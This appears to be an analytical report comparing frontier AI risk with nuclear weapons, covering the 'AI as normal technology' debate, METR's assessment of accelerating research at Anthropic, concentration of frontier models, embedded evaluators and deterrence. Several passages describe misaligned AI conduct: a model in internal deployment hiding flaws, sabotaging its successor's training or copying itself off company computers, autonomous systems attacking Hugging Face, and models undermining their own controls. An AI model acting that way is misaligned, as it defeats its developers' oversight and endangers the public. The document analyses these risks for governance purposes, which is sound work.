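Non-nuclear states have been more effective when they refused something a nuclear-armed state wanted. In the 1980s New Zealand closed its ports to ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its defence commitments to New Zealand in response, but the ships stayed away. If Germany or Italy joined the TPNW, it would have to have the American nuclear bombs on its territory removed within 90 days. That would be a larger change than anything the treaty has achieved so far, although the bombs might be moved elsewhere without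 any reduction in their number.

Uranium supplies give the treaty's members little leverage over nuclear-armed states. Kazakhstan, a party to the treaty, mines about two fifths of the world's uranium. If it refused to sell, nuclear power stations in several nuclear-armed states would have trouble, but the effect on those states' arsenals would be almost nothing, because the United States and Russia have far more fissile material than their weapons need and can keep reusing it.

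Non-nuclear states could also threaten to leave the NPT unless the five disarm. This might get the attention of governments that ignore the TPNW, since they strongly want to prevent new arsenals. But leaving would free the departing states and their neighbours to build nuclear weapons, and the countries that most want to abolish them have the least reason to carry out the threat.

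## Which AI harms would need wide adoption and which would not

Nine governments can use nuclear weapons, but a nuclear war could also kill people in countries that don't have them. Whether AI could be dangerous in the same way depends on the harm. Some harms could happen only if millions of people and companies used AI, while others would need only one group or company.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known argument that AI's effects depend on how people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades and with people still in control.

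### Why capabilities and effects move at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, which is developing new AI methods, from innovation, which is making products that use them. People and organisations then have to adopt the products, and diffusion through the whole economy takes longer still. Each stage has its own limits on speed. A hospital that wants to use a new model has to find a suitable product, train its staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators, however quickly the developer trained the model.

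Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), reports that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day. It also reports that the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. These figures are now old, and OpenAI's next major release sharply increased the use of thinking models, but they still show that people can have access to a capability without using it regularly.

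According to the guide's summary of the thesis, AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers create it. This gives companies, governments and individuals many chances to shape the results, so Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than most about how fast capabilities grow.

Even if all of AI's harms come from deployment, some may need very little of it. Deployment can mean one criminal using a model once or every hospital in a country relying on it. Like a model, a nuclear missile has to be used before it can hurt anyone, but one valid order is enough to destroy a city.

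Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is that better models do not remove the barriers to diffusion. Their separate safety argument is that people can control AI systems without solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the aims its developers intend. They think such control is not especially hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. In the guide, they accept that a reader could believe one argument and reject the other.

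### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly, citing ordinary American growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and pay even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. But he was much more worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and abilities that developers do not foresee. He thought these dangers could justify a government stopping companies from selling some AI products.

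Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They pointed out that their case on misuse had never relied on slow diffusion, because an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. This concession is important for anyone who had taken comfort from the economic argument, since a criminal can start using a new model the day it becomes available, even though a company may need ten years to reorganise its work around AI.

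Their safety case depends instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their main example is software that finds security flaws. For years, automatic tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Yet defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

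One argument about biological attacks is that AI may supply information, but the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make these harder to obtain, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Libya's failed nuclear programme illustrates how much practical skill can matter.

Kapoor and Narayanan also still object to restricting AI models. They argue that nuclear non-proliferation was costly but at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs fissile material. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so they expect restrictions to delay the spread of AI capabilities by months at most, while requiring governments to take ever more power over what companies and researchers may publish. They are more open to modest measures, such as testing models before release, if these give defenders time to prepare.

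The weakness in this position is that slow adoption, though reassuring about jobs, holds back defenders, while attackers don't have to wait for it. A school or a small hospital cannot protect itself with AI until someone has found the money, bought the tools and learned to use them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such places are at real risk. They recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they describe American government investment in resilience as underwhelming.

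Resilience also helps more with damage that can be repaired, such as hospital records that can be restored from a backup after a cyberattack, than with deaths in an epidemic.

### How many users each harm needs

The table sorts some proposed harms by who would have to use AI for them to happen.

| Harm | Who has to use AI | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Employers across the economy | Companies reorganise their work so that they need fewer people |
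| Dependence, such as lost skills or attachment to chatbots | Millions of individuals | People use AI often and for a long time |
| A major cyberattack or biological attack | One person or group | The attacker gets past defences and, for a biological attack, makes and spreads a pathogen |
| Seizure of power by a small group | A few leaders and the institutions they control | AI replaces people who could have refused to help |
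| Loss of control during internal deployment | One developer | A model acts against its developer's wishes, avoids detection and gains power outside the company |

A misuse attack needs only one user, but its likelihood still depends on how many people have access to a capable model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year one user in ten million attempts a serious attack and 1 per cent of attempts succeed. A thousand users would then produce about one successful attack every million years, while a billion would produce about one a year. Access and economic diffusion therefore need separate treatment, because a billion people could have access to a model years before it changed how most companies work.

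A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and some may refuse. In 2025 Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research group, argued that AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. Seizing power this way would need wider adoption than a cyberattack does, because an army or a ministry would first have to rely on AI for essential tasks. It would not need adoption by the general public, and one institution might adopt AI on a leader's orders much faster than a whole economy would.

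Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model inside the company, before or without public release. Engineers might have a new model write code, run experiments and help train its successor. If the model had aims its developers did not intend, it might hide flaws in its work, interfere with the successor's training or copy itself to computers outside the company. None of this would require customers to use the model. However, an escaped model could probably do more damage in a society that already widely relied on AI.

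A technology can cause a catastrophe without being widely adopted. A few leaders could start a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people, however many countries used nuclear power. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss the last three rows of the table just because most companies have been slow to adopt AI.

The comparison with nuclear weapons does not show that a few people could use AI to cause a catastrophe. The United States demonstrated what nuclear bombs could do in 1945, when it tested one in July and destroyed two cities in August. There has been no comparable demonstration for AI. The case that a few people could do this with AI depends on tests of limited abilities and on forecasts about future models, and each proposed harm needs its own evidence.

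### Faster AI research inside one company

Some of the best evidence about internal deployment comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks with clear right answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to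 AI assistance.

METR's main estimate, from an index that combines many test scores, is that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

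Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Even the published figures depend partly on models the public could not use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could have seen a single jump followed by a return to the usual pace. Adding recent internal models made a lasting acceleration much harder to deny.

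Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both better software methods and more computing power. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra puts the required increase in software progress at two to three times.

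Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times faster would then take four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the current figure to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times, though people often judge their own productivity poorly.

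Anthropic's own published measure is weaker evidence. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code.

METR's assessment shows that a developer can speed up AI progress by using its own models, whether or not its customers have learned to use them. The pace of capability growth therefore matters more than Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis suggests. If Anthropic now makes two years' worth of progress in one year, schools and hospitals have half as long to prepare for each new capability.

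It does not show that a model has escaped anyone's control or is about to. Faster research is not itself a catastrophe, and performance on well-specified tasks may be a poor guide to messier work. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

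Anthropic has another threshold, for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it might meet this threshold imminently. Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks the company had probably crossed it already.

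### Whether limits outside the model would hold

Many critics of Narayanan and Kapoor expect this acceleration to compound through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, with less and less human help. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research quickly leads to superhuman AI, considers this central to the disagreement. He was surprised that the original essay barely mentioned it.

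Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of METR's results would produce superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz reads the results similarly and thinks such rapid progress would probably kill everyone, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet an obstacle. The extrapolation depends on the assumption that each improvement makes the next one come sooner, but the growing difficulty of finding new ideas tends to slow progress.

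In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI's power are outside the AI system and a model cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, even if a model designed a better chip in an afternoon, a factory would still have to make it, and someone would have to connect a model to a power grid before it could run one.

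The two sides also disagree about how far AI could surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters for safety because a model that could talk people into anything might not need to break through external limits. Alexander objected that there is no reason to think evolution made humans as good at forecasting as possible. They replied that human ability comes from tools and training, including AI, and not just from biology. This is reasonable, but it makes their prediction harder to test, because the humans AI is compared with improve whenever AI does.

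The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will be able to do everything a human can do, but better. That may be the right question about jobs, since people could keep working at whatever AI did badly. It matters less for harms that need few users, because a model that was excellent at breaking into computers and poor at everything else could still help one group cause a disaster.

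External limits are a good reason to doubt that superhuman research would give a model unlimited power within days. They are a weaker reason to doubt that a developer or an army could cause a catastrophe, because the people in charge can remove many of the limits by giving a model access to money, laboratories or weapons, and competition may push them to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the limits are, and should be, external, so their view is partly a recommendation that people could ignore.

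Control of nuclear weapons depends on external limits such as code locks and two-person rules, and human checks can fail, as they did at Minot Air Force Base in 2007. Controls on a capable AI model might have to be stronger, because the model, unlike a warhead, could search for ways around them.

According to Lorica, a METR study found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. That is evidence against a limit on building better models, at least in the short term, but it is little evidence about whether banks, factories and governments would limit what those models could do.

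In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity of that kind, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's findings fall short of such a discontinuity, since Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. But the findings are hard to reconcile with the guide's statement, only 14 months earlier, that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

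## How few developers and governments control frontier AI

Anthropic, which METR studied, is one of very few companies whose models are good enough to speed up their own development. How many companies hold frontier AI depends on what counts as holding it. A nuclear-armed state normally has its warheads, the plants to make more and the authority to use them. With AI, different people can have the models, the means to make more and the authority to use them.

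### Three ways to hold a frontier model

One way to hold a model is to have its weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers. Another is to be able to train an equal model, which takes chips, data, skilled staff and methods that developers keep secret. A third is to have the authority to deploy the model, which means deciding who may use it and for what, including inside the company that built it.

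People who have a model's weights often could not have produced them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, came with the full recipe for its training data. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run other developers' models for customers, but their contracts limit what they may do with those models, much as Germany stores American nuclear bombs but cannot decide to use them.

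| Way of holding | Strongest public models, December 2026 | Models a few months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Having the weights | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and some cloud partners | Anyone with suitable computers |
| Being able to train an equal model | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Roughly eight to ten more companies, mostly American or Chinese |
| Authority to deploy | A few executives at each of the three developers | Anyone who has the weights |

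All three leading developers are American, although Google's AI division, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. xAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, could become a fourth. According to International Business Times UK, Musk said in November 2026 that xAI's upcoming Grok 4.8 model was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus within two or three months. Companies further behind include Amazon and Meta in the United States, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and possibly Mistral in France. This count is rough because nobody knows what models a company could train until it has trained them.

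### Computing power and unreleased models

AI computing power is concentrated in two countries. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent of this capacity, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The figures date from March 2025 and cover only a fraction of the world's AI chips, so the true shares may be rather different now.

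Leading developers also use stronger models than they sell. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published data on the company's unreleased and public models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, gives the scores on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, scored 179.4. An internal model from September had already reached 181.8, and one from November scored 186.3. The November model's gain over Fable 5.2 was larger than Fable 5.1's gain over Fable 5.

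Anthropic had a better model in September than the public could use in early December. OpenAI has disclosed an unreleased model that beats its best public one on one of OpenAI's own measures. Outsiders who judge the frontier by the models they can buy will therefore tend to underestimate it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the date when a public closed model first matched the score of each of the best open-weight models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for computer security alone, using data from the research group Epoch AI.

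| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Computer security, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is shortest on the day of a release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and its lag has grown each day since. The longer lag on security is somewhat reassuring, because break-ins are among the harms that a single user can cause. But Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so all of these lags could be underestimates.

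Mozilla also found that open models were catching up. The length of task they could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would match closed ones in under a year. However, Mozilla campaigns for open software, and its analysis came out before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. At the new pace, being three months behind Anthropic means missing as much progress as being six months behind did before.

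### Copying and theft

A developer can narrow the gap by distillation, training its own model on another model's answers. The new model gains much of the other's ability and costs far less than one developed independently. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. Developers can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but anyone who sells access to a model takes some risk of distillation. A model that only employees can use is much safer from copying, which gives a company another reason to keep its best models internal.

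Stealing a model's weights would give the thief the whole model at once. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Developers now guard their strongest models far more closely, but a foreign intelligence service would be far more capable than whoever leaked LLaMA. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to work on protecting its weights.

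Someone who stole a frontier model would have that model but would not gain the ability to train the next one. AI is progressing so fast that the stolen model might be well behind the frontier within a year, though it could still be good enough for an attack.

### Falling computing needs

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is lower than outsiders had usually guessed. Kaplan's explanation is that better methods have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs.

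By a rough calculation, many large companies and most governments could afford such a run. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on paper and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 30,000 of them would need about three months to perform 10^26 operations (10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds). Renting them at two dollars an hour each would cost around 140 million dollars.

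They would probably still get a worse model than Anthropic's, because they don't have its methods. The final training run is also only part of the cost. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.

The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. One commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that Kaplan's statement would be true even if the largest Claude models had used more. backslashN is still alarmed, because many proposals for international agreements on AI depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. If a strong model needs fewer chips than the proposals assume, a secret project could use a cluster too small to be monitored.

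The disclosure also creates a problem for existing law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said could miss some of the most capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25, which the European Union's AI Act already uses. McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

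Even a lower threshold will go out of date, because the computation needed to train a model of a given ability shrinks quickly, unlike the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (2025), estimated that training methods become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and under 3 × 10^24 in two years.

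### Whether chips can do the work of uranium

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan object to AI non-proliferation because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They consider chip export controls reasonable for protecting a country's lead, but nearly useless for keeping a dangerous capability from the public, because open-weight models and paid access to closed ones are so common. A government serious about non-proliferation would have to restrict both. They add that one cheaper way of training models could undo a country's defence if it relied mainly on non-proliferation. Kaplan's figures make this last point stronger than it was when they wrote the essay.

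But frontier AI has a physical bottleneck. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare chips to uranium for this reason and want governments to know where every advanced chip is. The comparison is common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material.

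American export controls have restricted China's access to the best chips since 2022, yet Moonshot was only about two months behind with its latest model, partly because Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times, for its November article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

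If Moonshot's models were still two months behind at release, its best model would be five months behind on average with a release every six months (2 + 3), and eight months behind with one every twelve months (2 + 6). The forecast is weak evidence about what will happen, because it comes from anonymous sources and the rule is only weeks old. It is better evidence that chips limit what a strong developer can do, since Moonshot would otherwise have little reason to expect a delay.

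Chips are harder to control than uranium. They have many ordinary uses, they give off no radiation, and one chip can work for a different user every hour. The computing power needed for any given AI ability also keeps falling. Chip controls can therefore help a few companies stay at the frontier for years, but they can only delay the spread of today's abilities to many others. The delay helps less against a criminal, who may need only last year's model, than against a rival government that wants the newest one. Controls on China do nothing to stop an American company, which already has the chips, from losing control of a model it deploys internally.

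### Who can release a model and who can stop it

Inside a company, very few people decide whether to release a frontier model. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". At OpenAI, executives decide, but a safety committee of the board can delay or halt a release. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also has a board, but its two founders hold about half of the shareholder votes.

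A board with the formal power to remove an executive may not be able to enforce its decision. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Employees can therefore check a board by refusing to cooperate, and they could check an executive the same way, but this check would weaken if AI did more of their work.

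Nuclear launch authority covers a single act that no leader has ordered since 1945, whereas authority over an AI model covers thousands of uses a day. Once an executive has approved internal deployment, ordinary engineers or other AI systems start most of those uses. Some controls on models resemble those on warheads. For example, Anthropic said in 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its model weights. According to 机器之心, Kaplan has also endorsed a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait some days before using a new internal model for AI research so that staff could test it.

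Governments have more power over sales than over internal use. The California law makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but American law does not appear to require a licence to train a frontier model or use one internally. The federal government can still put great pressure on a company. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which discourages federal contractors from using the company's products. They also mention that it could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

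### What outside assessors may see and publish

Testing models just before release is not enough. In 2026, autonomous AI systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside assessors work inside their companies, and both signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators.

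| Assessor | Company | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Six people with access similar to an employee's |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
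| Transluce | OpenAI | How well the company's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team at Anthropic has desks, company equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions. These terms are clearly better than those for a review that METR published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have blocked publication of that review, although it redacted nothing.

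The right to redact still matters a great deal, as METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic's research speed shows. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know where material was removed but have to trust METR about what it contained.

OpenAI's terms are narrower, according to Apollo's account of them, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*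 (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its own limits essential.

Several safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that OpenAI's program falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

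In some ways these assessors see more than IAEA inspectors do, because they can study how a system behaves and, at Anthropic, how staff use it. But they have access only when a developer invites them. An inspector's finding can lead the IAEA's board to refer a state to the Security Council, as happened with Iran, though the council may not act. An assessor who finds that a model is dangerous can publish a warning but cannot stop anyone from using the model.

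### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rival governments could try to stop a developer by force. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who was head of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a state tried to dominate others through superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might launch cyberattacks against a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre.

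Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a project endangers rivals because its builders could either lose control of it, putting everyone at risk, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else. Each great power therefore has a motive to sabotage its rivals' projects, and large data centres are hard to hide or defend. They think MAIM already describes relations between the great powers. To keep those relations stable, they recommend warning clearly about what would provoke an attack, being more open about data centres, and building them far from cities.

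Governments sometimes attack a dangerous programme before it produces a weapon, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear plants. But the United States and China, unlike Iran, could respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons. The strikes on Iran also left inspectors unable to say where its enriched uranium was, and AI model weights are much easier to copy and move than uranium.

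Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM also requires each side to see how close the other is to superintelligence, which is hard to judge. A government could miss a breakthrough that came from better methods, or attack a project that was no threat. Under mutual assured destruction, a state is supposed to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but MAIM would require it to strike first based on intelligence reports, so a false alarm could start a war between nuclear-armed states. Kaplan's disclosure adds to this problem, since smaller training runs are harder to find.

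### What countries without a frontier developer can do

Some of these countries control things that frontier developers need. The Dutch government can restrict ASML's exports, and Taiwan could restrict exports of chips. This gives them more leverage than Kazakhstan gets from supplying uranium, because nuclear-armed states can reuse old fissile material while AI developers keep needing new chips. Using that leverage against American companies would be risky, however, because both governments depend on the United States for their security.

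Control over access to a large market also gives some influence over developers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model in the EU, but a developer in California could still use the model in its own offices there.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

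The Compact's one advantage over the treaty banning nuclear weapons is that the United States and China, which have the leading developers, both belong to the G20 and will take part in the talks. Its disadvantage is that G20 declarations require unanimous agreement and are not binding. Russia joined the 2022 statement against nuclear threats but did not abide by it.

History also suggests that timing will matter. Hatz describes research by Boudreaux and colleagues on why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Moscow saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The NPT succeeded two decades later because both superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until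 they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like. China could view rules written around the three leading American companies much as Moscow viewed the Baruch Plan.

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, Business Quarter reported in December 2026 (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. A British law could at least bind DeepMind's staff and offices in London without American or Chinese agreement.

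## Whether commercial AI adoption pays for frontier AI risk

The leading AI developers sell access to their models and spend much of the money on building better ones. Wide adoption could therefore increase the danger from frontier AI, even if one user or company is enough to cause the worst harms. Nuclear arsenals differ in this respect, since no nuclear-armed state pays for its arsenal by selling electricity.

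### Who pays for nuclear weapons

The Manhattan Project had cost the American government about two billion dollars by the end of 1945. More than four fifths of this went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made fissile material, and only about 4 per cent to the laboratory at Los Alamos. No power reactor supplied a grid until 1954, when three states had already tested bombs.

Taxpayers still pay for the weapons. The campaign group ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent a record 118.8 billion dollars on them in 2025, including 69.2 billion by the United States, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026). China came second with 13.5 billion, and total spending rose 19 per cent from 2024, according to Middle East Online's *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals*. The number of power reactors barely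 changed in that time. ICAN has to guess at several secret budgets, and dollar figures understate what Russia and China get for their money, because wages there are lower.

### Civilian reactors that helped weapons programmes

Some reactors have produced both electricity and plutonium for weapons. Calder Hall in north-west England, which opened in 1956, supplied the public grid, but in its early years it mainly made plutonium for British bombs. The N Reactor at Hanford began making plutonium for American weapons in the 1960s. From 1966 a group of public utilities bought its steam to generate electricity, so their customers helped pay for a weapons plant.

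Russia stopped using new plutonium for weapons in the mid-1990s, but civilian demand kept production going. Three reactors in Siberia went on producing plutonium until 2008 or later because nearby towns depended on them for heat and power.

American warheads also need tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes the explosion more powerful. About 5.5 per cent of it decays every year, so the government must keep replacing it. Since 2003 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, has made tritium in a reactor at Watts Bar that also generates electricity for homes and businesses. The government pays the company for this, so electricity customers do not directly pay for warheads, but the government avoids the cost of a reactor built only for tritium.

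Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the civilian industry provides a larger and less visible subsidy. In *A Global Picture of Industrial Interdependencies Between Civil and Military Nuclear Infrastructures* (2018), they point out that the countries keenest on new nuclear power stations tend to have nuclear weapons or nuclear-powered submarines. A navy needs reactor engineers and specialist suppliers, but it orders submarines irregularly. Civilian projects can keep both in work between orders, with electricity customers paying. Stirling and Johnstone think this helps explain why the British government backed the Hinkley Point C power station at a guaranteed price about twice the market price then. Rolls-Royce, which makes the navy's reactors, argued in 2017 that a programme of small civilian reactors would relieve the defence ministry of the burden of maintaining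 skills.

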